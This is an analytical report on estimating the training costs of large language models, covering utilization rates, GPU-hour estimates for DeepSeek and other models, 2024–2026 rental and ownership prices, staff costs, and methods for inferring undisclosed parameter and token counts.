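A.X K1 has 33 billion active parameters. The three training stages add up to 9.3 trillion tokens, though SK Telecom also gives a rounded total of 10 trillion. The 6ND formula gives 1.8 to 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training, so utilization over the whole run was 19–21%, about half the planned 39% and well below the 31% in the best test.

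The gap between the test and the full run probably widened because the first days were slower, training on longer sequences takes more time per token, and interruptions must have taken some time. The speeds in the table may also include attention and other operations that 6ND leaves out. An outsider who used DeepSeek's 384 TFLOP/s would have estimated 1.3 to 1.4 million GPU-hours for this model, about half the true number. The H200 and the H800 have the same peak speed, but the network and the software made the H200 run much slower.

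#### NVIDIA's benchmarks for DeepSeek-V3

NVIDIA measured how fast its training software, Megatron-Core, can train V3 on three kinds of chip. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives the speeds in TFLOP/s and tokens per second. The last two columns below are calculated from the tokens per second using 6N and the 16-bit peak, so they are comparable with the 35% for DeepSeek's own run.

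| Chip and format | TFLOP/s reported by NVIDIA | Tokens per second per GPU | Utilization | GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 368 | 1,412 | 32% | 2.9 million |
| GB200, 16-bit | 857 | 3,298 | 29% | 1.2 million |
| GB200, 8-bit | 1,048 | 4,020 | 36% | 1.0 million |
| GB300, 8-bit | 1,233 | 4,730 | 42% | 0.9 million |

DeepSeek processed about 1,540 tokens per second on each H800 GPU, 9% more than NVIDIA's software processed on each H100, even though the H800 has slower links. DeepSeek had designed the model around the hardware's limits, for example by sending each token to experts on at most four servers.

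NVIDIA's TFLOP/s figures imply about 261 billion operations per token, 17% more than 6N. Attention and the module that predicts a second token would roughly account for the difference. Dividing NVIDIA's 1,233 TFLOP/s for the GB300 by the chip's peak would give a utilization of 49%, which is too high to use with 6ND because 6ND leaves out the extra operations.

These are benchmark results, and a full run will be slower. NVIDIA forced the router to send every expert the same number of tokens, but in real training some experts get more than others, and the rest have to wait for them to finish. A benchmark is also too short to include much downtime. The Llama 3.1 405B example in NVIDIA's instructions runs 50 steps in about 16 minutes, while Meta's actual training run typically went about three hours between interruptions.

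The two full runs on Blackwell chips (the NVIDIA generation that includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300) had much lower utilization than the benchmarks. A.X K2 reached 23% on B200s, and the Beam model reached 18% on B300s. Hardware may explain part of the difference, because the GB200 and GB300 systems in NVIDIA's tests connect 72 GPUs with fast links, while A.X K2's servers held eight GPUs each.

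Newer chips save time even at lower utilization. A.X K2 processed about 2,650 tokens per second per GPU, compared with about 1,000 for A.X K1, which has the same number of active parameters.

### What lowers utilization

Even when a job runs without interruptions, chips spend part of their time waiting. A developer splits a large model's layers among groups of chips that work like an assembly line. At the start of each batch, the chips with the last layers wait for the first results to reach them. At the end, they run out of work first, because the backward pass finishes at the first layers. Zhao and colleagues found that 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second training step for DeepSeek-V3, or about 10%, was idle time of this kind.

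Communication also takes up time and hardware. During V3's training, up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 handled communication instead of calculation. NVIDIA found that on H100s with standard software, sending tokens between experts would take nearly half of each step, because the 64 GPUs that share a set of experts are spread across eight servers. On the GB200, one fast network connects all 64, and the main bottleneck became the CPU, which couldn't issue instructions quickly enough to keep the GPUs busy.

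Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently than dense ones because they do little arithmetic for the amount of data they move. Each expert multiplies small matrices, which leave some of a chip's arithmetic units unused, and sorting the tokens by expert takes about 9% of a layer's time even in NVIDIA's optimized software. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance reached 55% utilization training a dense 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. But that run used older chips, which are easier to supply with data fast enough because their peak speed is lower.

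Adding chips to a job also tends to lower utilization. Meta's utilization fell from 43% to 41% when it went from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384, because it kept the batch at 16 million tokens and each group of GPUs had fewer tokens to process per step.

#### Long sequences

Utilization for long sequences depends heavily on whether the operation count includes attention. NVIDIA tested Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model with 22 billion active parameters, on GB300s at two sequence lengths:

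| Sequence length | TFLOP/s reported by NVIDIA | Tokens per second per GPU | Utilization based on 6N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 974 | 6,583 | 35% |
| 131,072 | 1,150 | 1,556 | 8% |

The chips performed more operations per second on the long sequences, but most of those operations were attention. Anyone estimating hours from 6ND alone, which omits attention, would have to use a utilization rate of 8%. For a model that trains mostly on long sequences, it is better to count attention in both the operations and the utilization rate. The Beam team's utilization figure fell from 21% to 13.7% when it trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens. Part of that drop may come from attention operations that the team's formula leaves out.

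#### Extra work that the operation count leaves out

Some measures that keep training stable take time without adding to C. The prediction error sometimes jumped while DeepSeek was training its V4 models, and DeepSeek traced these spikes to the experts. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a safeguard, Anticipatory Routing, that chooses the experts for each batch with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. This requires an extra forward pass in advance and makes training take about 20% longer while it is active.

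The chips perform more operations, but 6ND doesn't count the extra ones because the model still trains on the same number of tokens. Utilization of 30% would drop to 25% while the safeguard was on. DeepSeek's software turned it on only after a spike and a short rollback to an earlier checkpoint, then turned it off again later. If the safeguard were active for a tenth of a run, it would add 2% to the GPU-hours. DeepSeek describes the overall cost as negligible.

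Design choices can have similar effects. A.X K2 includes a step that limits extreme values inside the model. It hardly changes the operation count but reduces training speed by about 5%.

### Which utilization to assume

Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilization for large distributed runs. That range fits dense models, but most mixture-of-experts runs in 2026 fell under it. The ranges below apply to a whole pretraining run, including downtime. They assume that operations are counted as 6ND with active parameters, that utilization is measured against the dense 16-bit peak, and that training is mostly on short sequences.

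| Chip | Type of model | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800, H200 | Large dense model | 33–40% | 36% |
| H100, H800, H200 | Mixture of experts | 20–35% | 28% |
| B200, B300, GB200, GB300 | Mixture of experts | 18–38% | 25% |

The first row relies mainly on Llama 3.1 405B. The second row's range runs from A.X K1 at the bottom to DeepSeek-V3 at the top. The third row draws on two full runs, A.X K2 and Beam, and its upper end is NVIDIA's GB300 benchmark reduced by 10% for downtime. A run by a strong engineering team on its developer's own cluster probably belongs in the upper half of a range, and a first large run on rented chips probably belongs in the lower half.

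For dense models on Blackwell chips, 25–40% utilization is a reasonable guess, but there is no run above to check it against. For TPUs, Google reported 46% for PaLM, a dense model, on a chip several generations older than Ironwood. That figure counted attention and excluded downtime, and a range of 30–45% would allow for both.

The GPU-hour estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro depends heavily on the assumed GPU and utilization. Its pretraining took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 6ND. If DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, the middle utilization value of 28% gives 9.7 million GPU-hours, with a range of 7.8 to 13.6 million. On GB200s at 25% utilization, the same training would take 4.3 million GPU-hours, with a range of 2.8 to 6.0 million. Much of V4-Pro's training used longer sequences than V3's did, which makes the upper half of each range more likely.

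## Converting GPU-hours into dollars

The cost of a GPU-hour depends on whether the developer rents or owns its chips. A renter pays the market rate, while an owner's cost is a share of the purchase price plus electricity and upkeep. Both costs vary widely. In September 2026, advertised rental prices for a data-center GPU ranged from $1.99 an hour at small providers to $14.24 at the largest clouds, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Knowing the chip, the type of contract and the date can narrow that range considerably.

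### Rental prices since 2024

On-demand customers pay a posted hourly price and can leave at any time. Contract customers commit to a number of chips for months or years at a negotiated price, often paying a quarter up front. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on the firm's monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, reports that most rental business is on contracts of six months or more. AI labs dominate the four- and five-year deals, which can cover 24,000 chips or more. Few providers could supply thousands of GPUs on demand for two months, so a contract price is usually better for estimating the cost of a large training run.

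The next table shows H100 prices in dollars per GPU-hour from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite averages prices across many sellers, with extra weight for the largest clouds. The ranges cover the middle half of the market.

| Period | Composite | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 5.78 | not listed | 2.50–3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
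| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | not listed | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

Contract prices fell by about 40% between early 2024 and October 2025, then regained most of the loss within six months as demand for running AI models outgrew the supply of chips. The composite barely moved during that rebound because, according to SemiAnalysis, providers change their posted prices only occasionally, often after the contract market has shifted. An estimate based on posted prices in March 2026 would have missed a 40% increase in contract prices.

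The public figures for late 2026 are mostly short-term prices. Akash Network (2026), a computing marketplace, gives August medians of on-demand prices posted by 69 providers. The September row comes from Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, as reported by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The November row comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not explain how it calculates its "implied" prices.

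| Date | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | $3.38 | $4.47 | $6.22 | $7.98 |
| September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | not listed |
| November 28, 2026 | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | $10.85 |

These rows measure different things, so the changes between them are only a rough guide to the trend. Ornn's B200 prices are directly comparable with each other. According to the investor Tunguz, the B200 rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. The H200 rose from about $2.03 to $3.15 over the same six weeks. The B200's September price of $6.75 is nearly three times its March price.

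Transaction prices and advertised prices can differ even for the same chip in the same week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October, an index of actual H100 transactions at smaller clouds stood at $2.74 an hour, roughly a fifth below the median advertised price of $3.53.

Averages across several chips can mislead too. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that the median price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. That group includes both the B200 and a gaming card, the RTX 5090, and the listings change from month to month, so part of the increase may come from changes in which products were listed.

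Prices may be changing direction again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. The B300's price fell 5.7% in the last full week of November, while the other three chips became more expensive.

#### Contracts for newer chips

Only subscribers can see SemiAnalysis's contract prices for the H200 and Blackwell chips, so everyone else has to estimate them. At the end of 2024 and through most of 2025, a one-year H100 contract cost about a third less than on-demand rental. The same discount would put a one-year B200 contract at around $4.20 in August 2026. The real price was probably higher, because providers have less reason to offer discounts when they are sold out. In early 2026, some H100 customers renewed at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

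#### The cheapest chip per operation

A B200 has 2.3 times the H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. Renting one cost 1.8 times as much as renting an H100 in August and 3.2 times as much in late November. At typical utilization rates for mixture-of-experts models (28% on the H100 and 25% on the B200), the same training run would have cost about 9% less on B200s than on H100s at August prices and 60% more at November prices. SemiAnalysis noted in April that training can be cheapest on H100s, but that newer systems are better for serving large models.

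Customers pay more for an H200 than for an H100 because it has more memory, but it is no faster at arithmetic. Training on H200s at $6.88 per hour would therefore have cost more than twice as much per operation as training on H100s at $2.95 per hour, unless the extra memory improved utilization.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

The best-known training cost in AI is one multiplication. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million H800-hours for V3 and assumed a rental price of $2 per hour:

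| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer sequences | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek wrote beside the table that the total covers only V3's official training and leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries and the price of the cluster, since the $2 is a hypothetical rent for chips that DeepSeek already had.

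Few people noticed the caveat at first. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, commentators compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He thought DeepSeek had trained a good model cheaply, but that the gap was much smaller than people were suggesting. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history.

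These figures are compatible because DeepSeek's covers one run, while SemiAnalysis's covers all the machines a company bought over several years. The dispute was mostly about which of the two to compare with an American company's budget. DeepSeek's total research and development compute spending would have been $25–45 million if V3 was its only final run in the period and final runs made up the same 12–23% share of that spending as at MiniMax and Z.ai.

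The inputs are credible, though some skeptics doubted the run itself. The GPU-hours imply 35% utilization, close to what NVIDIA later measured for the same model on H100s. The price of $2 per GPU-hour was also fair, because one-year H100 contracts cost $1.90–2.10 in the last quarter of 2024, around when V3 trained. The total would have been $7.9–8.8 million at on-demand prices and $10.9 million at the composite price.

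The $2 rate required a one-year commitment, but DeepSeek's run took only about 57 days on 2,048 GPUs. Renting that many GPUs for a year would cost $36 million, so a customer repeating the run would pay $5.6 million for it only if they had other uses for the GPUs during the remaining ten months.

### The cost of owning the chips

An owner's cost per hour depends on how long the hardware stays useful and how much of that time it spends working:

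cost per GPU-hour = purchase price × 1.23 ÷ (8,760 × years of useful life × share of hours used) + energy + operation

The purchase price covers one GPU and its portion of the server. A year has 8,760 hours. The share of hours used is the fraction of a chip's life spent assigned to a job. Utilization, the fraction of peak speed achieved, is separate, so a chip that trains a model around the clock at 35% of its peak speed has a 100% share of hours used.

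The factor of 1.23 adds the cost of the network between servers. It comes from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which is also the source of the general method. The factor is based on an estimate that this network makes up 19% of the total price of a standard Nvidia H100 cluster. Everything else makes up the remaining 81%, and 100 ÷ 81 is 1.23. The true share depends on the cluster's size and design.

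A server with eight H100s sells for $400,000 or more in 2026, according to Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive*, a cloud vendor's guide. That is $50,000 per GPU, or $61,500 with networking. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a bare chip by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server. Applying that to the price of about $31,000 that IntuitionLabs lists for a new H100 card in August 2026, then adding networking, gives a similar figure of $62,500. Companies that buy tens of thousands of chips probably pay less.

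Electricity adds little to the cost of a GPU-hour. Epoch AI calculates that an H100 server draws 1.82 times the rated power of its GPUs, and that cooling and other overhead add another 8% in an efficient data center. An H100 rated at 700 watts therefore needs up to 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about 11 cents per hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The next table gives the resulting cost per H100-hour, leaving out operation.

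| Useful life | 60% of hours used | 90% of hours used |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | $4.01 | $2.71 |
| Six years | $2.06 | $1.41 |

Doubling the useful life halves the hardware cost per hour, and raising the share of hours used from 60% to 90% cuts it by a third. The most expensive case is 2.8 times as expensive as the least, even though the machine and its purchase price are the same in both.

*The Architecture of the Future*, from the investment newsletter Temple 8, gives a B200 purchase price of about $40,000 in late 2025, but this is weak evidence. If that price covers only the bare chip, adding the server and network brings it to about $81,000. A server with eight B200s draws about 14.3 kilowatts, so electricity costs around 15 cents per GPU-hour. The same four cases then range from $1.86 to $5.27 per GPU-hour, all far below the November rental price of $9.52. Temple 8 expected the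 purchase price to rise during 2026 as memory became more expensive, which would close some of the gap.

#### Three years or six

Since late 2025, the H100 rental market has shifted in favor of spreading a GPU's cost over six years. Before then, most people in the industry expected the chip's rental price to collapse once Blackwell chips were plentiful, and financial analysts criticized cloud companies for using such a long period. Michael Burry, an investor who bets against overvalued companies, accused large technology firms of inflating their profits this way. Some customers have since renewed H100 contracts through 2028, six years after the chip's release, and Ornn noted in September that buyers were paying more for the chip when an ordinary depreciation model would show its value falling.

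Cottier and colleagues avoid choosing a lifespan. They assume that hardware loses value as newer chips offer more computation per dollar, at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude (about 28%) per year, and charge a training run for the value lost while it lasts:

amortized cost = value of the chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

For a new H100 at $61,500, this gives $2.26 per hour before energy, equivalent to spreading the purchase price over 3.1 years of continuous use. If the developer bought the chip a year before the run, its value when the run starts is 72% of the purchase price, and the hourly cost falls to $1.64.

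Prices during the recent shortage don't fit this formula. Under it, an H100 would be worth 28% of its original price nearly four years after release. For a card that sells for $31,000 in 2026, that implies a launch price of about $109,000, several times the actual price. The formula may still hold over the long run, but applying it to chips bought in 2022 or 2023 will underestimate the cost of a 2026 run.

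#### What the ownership figures leave out

A rental price covers the building, the technicians, the interest on loans and the provider's profit. Cottier and colleagues leave out all four, except for any profit included in the hardware price. The formula's operation term should cover the building and technicians, but companies rarely publish these costs. Ownership figures that omit the operation term are too low.

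The share of hours used is just as hard to observe. A lab with a long queue of jobs might keep its chips busy 90% of the time. A lab that reserves a cluster for a single large run, and leaves it half-empty while staff prepare the next, might not reach 60%. It makes sense to charge the idle hours to the run if nobody else could have used the chips, and to the company's general costs if other teams could have.

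### Ownership and rental estimates for 41 models

Cottier and colleagues applied their method to 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten with the most training compute at its release. They combined the GPU-hours with 142 historical prices, 52 for buying hardware and 90 for renting it. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so they estimated a price from production costs and comparable GPUs.

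The cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Excluding models trained on TPUs raised the growth rate to about 3-fold per year. Costs estimated from rental prices grew at a similar rate of 2.5-fold per year, but were about twice as high on average as those based on owning the hardware. Stanford University's AI Index, which first published the rental estimates in 2024, put GPT-4 at $78 million and Gemini Ultra at $191 million. Cottier and colleagues' ownership estimates for the same models are $40 million and $30 million.

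The gap for Gemini Ultra is so wide because Google charges cloud customers much more for a TPU than it spends to make one. Cottier and colleagues therefore recommend the ownership method for frontier models. They consider rental prices reliable for estimating growth rates but not the costs of individual models.

The two-to-one ratio is an average from an earlier market, so halving a 2026 rental price is unreliable. With energy costs added, the depreciation formula gives $2.37 per hour for a new H100, almost the same as the hourly rate on a one-year contract in April. For a B200, it gives about $3.10 per hour, a third of the November rental price.

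Buying the hardware costs far more than using it for one run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the chips, servers and network behind GPT-4 cost $800 million, twenty times the amount they charge to the training run. The smaller figure measures what the training consumed, but judging who could have afforded to attempt it requires the larger one.

They also projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. GPT-4.5 is a partial check on the trend, which predicts a cost of about $220 million for a frontier model released two years after GPT-4. Denain and Wu's ranges give roughly $390 million for GPT-4.5 at rental prices, or $195 million after halving, so the trend was about right in early 2025. It is less clear that costs have kept up since then. The 10²⁶ FLOP ceiling for most of the 2026 Claude models corresponds to only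 about $140 million at $2 per hour, although larger models may exist.

Epoch AI, where most of the team worked, has since published newer inputs for parts of this calculation, including the 2025 figures for server power and cooling used above. Denain and Wu, also at Epoch AI, have revisited the cost of experiments. The 2024 paper assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. That looks low beside the roughly tenfold ratio Denain and Wu found in OpenAI's 2024 spending, even though the OpenAI figure also covers research that didn't lead to any particular model.

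### Staff

The price of a GPU-hour doesn't include the salaries of the people who develop the model. Cottier and colleagues estimated these for GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B by counting the contributors listed for each model. For most of the models, they assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of their working time on the project, with a range of 5% to 80%, and cost the company $330,000 a year including shares. GPT-4 had 284 contributors, equivalent to about 57 full-time employees, or $19 million per year of development.

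Staff made up 29–49% of the total development cost of these models, computing hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. Excluding employee equity, the staff portion falls to about a fifth to a third. The highest figure, 49% for Gemini Ultra, is probably unusual because Google's own chips are cheap for the company and the Gemini paper listed 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little.

These percentages refer to the whole development of a model, experiments included, so they don't apply directly to the cost of a training run. To use them, an estimator first needs the compute cost of development:

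staff cost = compute cost of development × staff share ÷ (1 − staff share)

If staff account for 29% of the combined cost of staff and compute, they add 41% to the compute cost. If they account for 49%, they add 96%. GPT-4's hardware cost about $90 million over its whole development, so even a 41% addition means tens of millions of dollars in pay. The staff share changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but Cottier and colleagues warn against projecting it onto later models from four examples. Compute budgets and pay have both risen a lot since 2023.

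### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

V4-Pro's pretraining took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. At the 35% utilization DeepSeek achieved with V3, that is about 7.8 million GPU-hours on H100s or equally fast chips. The next table shows the cost of those hours both ways, using midpoints for the contract ranges.

| Basis | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $13.3 million |
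| One-year contract, April 2026 | $2.40 | $18.7 million |
| Actual transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $21.4 million |
| Advertised median, October 2026 | $3.53 | $27.5 million |
| Ownership, six years, 90% of hours used | $1.41 | $11.0 million |
| Ownership, six years, 60% of hours used | $2.06 | $16.1 million |
| Ownership, three years, 90% of hours used | $2.71 | $21.1 million |
| Ownership, three years, 60% of hours used | $4.01 | $31.3 million |

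The two methods give about the same range, and $20 million is a reasonable single figure. For comparison with V3, at the same price of $2 per GPU-hour, V4-Pro's pretraining costs $15.6 million. That is about three times V3's $5.3 million, and the whole difference comes from the number of operations.

The October 2025 contract row best matches what a customer would have paid while a model released in 2026 was training. Someone planning to repeat the run at the end of 2026 should start from the October 2026 prices. They should also allow for lower utilization, because 35% is at the top of the range for models of this type. At 28%, every cost in the table rises by a quarter.

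DeepSeek's actual hardware and prices may differ from all of these. It operates in China, where export controls limit which Nvidia chips it can buy, and its electricity, server prices and financing may not match American ones. On GB200s at 25% utilization, pretraining would take 4.3 million hours. Renting them would cost $41 million at the B200's November price, which is double the H100 figure, though the chip finishes the work in about half the hours.

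The estimate also covers only pretraining. Post-training, experiments and staff would add to the cost, and buying the machines would require far more cash at the start. To finish in 90 days at 35% utilization, DeepSeek would have needed about 3,600 H100s, which would cost more than $220 million at $61,500 each.

### Working backward from Magic's figures

When a company publishes both the compute and the cost of a training run, outsiders can check whether the two figures are compatible. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) makes this possible for two runs. Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, reports matching V4-Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, for about $0.5 million on GB200s. It also describes the compute it used as half of GPT-3's. Its next run used ten times as much compute and cost about $4 million.

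The first step is to estimate the number of operations. A fiftieth of V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 1.9 × 10²³, and half of GPT-3's total of about 3.1 × 10²³ is 1.6 × 10²³, so the two descriptions roughly agree. Magic's charts use 6ND, so the utilization rates in the previous section apply.

Rearranging the cost formula puts the two unknowns on one side:

price per GPU-hour ÷ utilization = cost × 3600 × peak FLOP/s ÷ C

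With the GB200's 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the right-hand side is $23–29 for the smaller run and $19–23 for the larger one. The published figures can't separate price from utilization, but each possible price implies a utilization rate:

| Price per GB200-hour | Utilization, $0.5 million run | Utilization, $4 million run |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 10–13% | 13–16% |
| $6.22 | 22–27% | 27–33% |
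| $9.52 | 33–41% | 42–51% |

The middle row uses the lowest GB200 listing in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*. Lowest listings can be unreliable (the same page has an H100 at 16 cents per hour), but this one is close to the B200's August and September prices. At $6.22, the smaller run's utilization is in the middle of the expected range for mixture-of-experts models on Blackwell chips, and the larger run's utilization is in the upper half. Magic's numbers are therefore plausible for a company renting at ordinary summer prices. At $3, Magic's chips would have been unusually slow. At the B200's November price, the larger run would have needed higher utilization than any Blackwell result in the previous section, including NVIDIA's benchmarks.

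The larger run used ten times as much compute but cost only eight times as much. Better utilization or a lower price could explain this, but so could rounding: if the true costs were $0.45 million and $4.5 million, the ratio would be exactly ten.

Magic also estimates that reaching the larger model's quality with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million. If Magic's method still cut the cost by a factor of 50 at that scale, DeepSeek's recipe would cost 50 × $4 million, or $200 million, which is consistent with that estimate. The factor is much less certain than the $4 million price. Magic derived it from curves fitted to its own tests of how well each model predicts unfamiliar text. In those tests, Magic's advantage over V4-Pro ranges from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to math problems, which would put the cost between $84 million and about $510 million.

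Magic's dollar figures, like DeepSeek's, leave out the cost of developing the training recipe. Magic attributes its efficiency to tens of separate changes and says its early attempts to scale up failed repeatedly.

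## Estimating parameters and tokens that a developer withholds

The developers of the leading closed models rarely publish parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours. Outsiders have to estimate them from public information: the price of using a model, its speed and benchmark scores, the number of chips the company has, and what its executives say about cost. None of these depends on training compute alone, so every method has to assume values for other factors that the developer also keeps secret.

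### Active parameters from the price of a token

Reading a user's prompt takes a forward pass, or 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters. Anyone who knew what a million input tokens cost the developer could solve for N:

N = cost of a million tokens × 3600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization ÷ (price per chip-hour × 2,000,000)

Developers publish the price of a token but not its cost, so an estimator has to subtract a gross margin, the share of the price left after paying for the chips. Claude Opus 4.6 sells for $5 per million input tokens, according to Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* (2026). The next table gives the active parameter count for several guesses about margin and utilization, assuming Anthropic served the model in 8-bit numbers on H100s that cost $2.40 an hour. Anthropic also uses Amazon's and Google's chips, which would change the result.

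| Gross margin on input tokens | At 60% utilization | At 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,340 billion | 890 billion |
| 80% | 890 billion | 590 billion |
| 85% | 670 billion | 450 billion |
| 90% | 450 billion | 300 billion |

The estimated parameter count is proportional to the share of the price that isn't margin, so it is very sensitive to the margin when the margin is high. Raising the margin from 85% to 90% reduces that share from 15% to 10%, which cuts the estimate by a third.

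A company-wide margin is also the wrong number to put in the formula, because margins differ between types of tokens. Customers pay far less for prompts that the system has recently processed. Opus output tokens sell for five times the price of input tokens, but Nesov estimated that they cost about sixteen times as much to produce in long conversations. Under those assumptions, the margin was 89% on input tokens and 64% on output tokens.

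Comparing two models from the same company avoids some of this guesswork. Mythos 5, a larger Anthropic model, sells for $10 per million input tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.6. If both have the same margin and run equally efficiently, Mythos 5 has twice as many active parameters. But prices also change for other reasons. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Opus 4.0 and 4.1, then $5 from Opus 4.5 onward. That drop could mean that the model shrank to a third of its size, but it also fits Nesov's view that the size stayed the same and Anthropic had moved the model to newer Amazon servers, which made it cheaper to run.

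### Parameters from the speed of an answer

To write a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, and for large models this takes longer than the arithmetic. The time per pass is therefore at least:

bytes of weights read ÷ memory bandwidth

This formula should use the total parameters, even though each token uses only the active ones. The chip designer Reiner Pope explained why on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A server handles many users at once, and their tokens go to different experts, so the chips have to fetch all the parameters on each pass. They also have to fetch the stored keys and values of every conversation, which take longer to read as conversations grow.

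DeepSeek-V3 shows how large the mistake can be. Its 671 billion parameters occupy 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Eight H200s can read about 38 terabytes per second in total, so one pass takes at least 17 milliseconds, which allows at most 57 passes per second. An estimator who saw 57 tokens per second and assumed that the chips read only active parameters would conclude that V3 has 671 billion active parameters, when it actually has 37 billion.

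Many servers also use speculative decoding, in which a lightweight component drafts several tokens and the full model checks them in a single pass. If each pass produces three tokens, V3 could run at about 170 tokens per second with the same weights. Using 4-bit weights would nearly double the speed again. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, which estimates how many users the world's chips could serve, warns that its results depend on both speculative decoding and weight precision. It uses the open model Kimi K2.6 as a stand-in for closed frontier models because little is known about their design.

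Speed works better as a limit on total size. Nesov assumes that users want up to 80 tokens per second and that each pass produces three, so a pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. Reading all the memory of a rack of GB300 chips takes 36 milliseconds, so the model has to fit in one rack. If half the rack's 20 terabytes hold weights, the model can have at most 10 trillion 8-bit parameters or 20 trillion 4-bit ones. A developer can exceed this limit by serving the model more slowly. The same reasoning gives a limit of 1.3 trillion parameters for 2023, but rumors put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion.

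Training compute depends on active parameters, so a limit on total parameters constrains it only loosely. Nesov assumes that large closed models use an eighth of their parameters on each token, while DeepSeek's recent open models use between a 35th and an 18th. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have 1.25 trillion active parameters on Nesov's assumption, but 290 to 560 billion at DeepSeek's ratios.

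### Tokens from an assumed ratio

For a given amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. A compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters lies between these extremes and gives the best predictions for that compute. If a developer used this ratio, an estimator who knows the number of parameters (N) can calculate the number of tokens (D).

The usual starting points for the ratio of training tokens to parameters are about 20, from Chinchilla, and about 40, from Llama 3.1 405B. Mixture-of-experts models need more tokens per active parameter. Based on published experiments, Nesov multiplies the dense ratio of 40 by three if an eighth of the parameters are active, which gives 120, and by six if a thirtieth are, which gives 240. *Slowdown After 2028* also arrives at 240 for very sparse models.

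Models with published figures are a test of the rule.

| Model | Total ÷ active parameters | Training tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 400 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 670 |
| Trinity Large | 31 | 1,310 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 2,460 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 35 | 2,810 |

Llama 3.1 405B fits the rule because Meta chose its size this way. All the other models trained on far more data than the rule predicts. Assuming 240 tokens per parameter would give V4-Pro 12 trillion training tokens instead of 33 trillion, and the compute estimate would be 2.8 times too low. For V4.1-Flash, the estimate would be 12 times too low.

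Developers depart from the optimum because they also pay to run the model. A smaller model trained for longer costs more to train but less per token it generates. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* adds that reasoning models generate many tokens before they answer, which makes fast generation more valuable. It also notes that the optimum moved when researchers switched from Kaplan and colleagues' advice to Hoffmann and colleagues', which by itself led to smaller models trained on more data. A fixed ratio of tokens to parameters is therefore a reasonable guess for a company's largest model but a poor one for its cheaper models.

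The ratio could also rise with scale. A commenter on Nesov's post cited Farseer, a newer scaling law that predicts larger models need more tokens per parameter. Nesov expects the ratio to stay roughly stable and points out that Farseer's experiments used at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, several orders of magnitude less than a frontier run.

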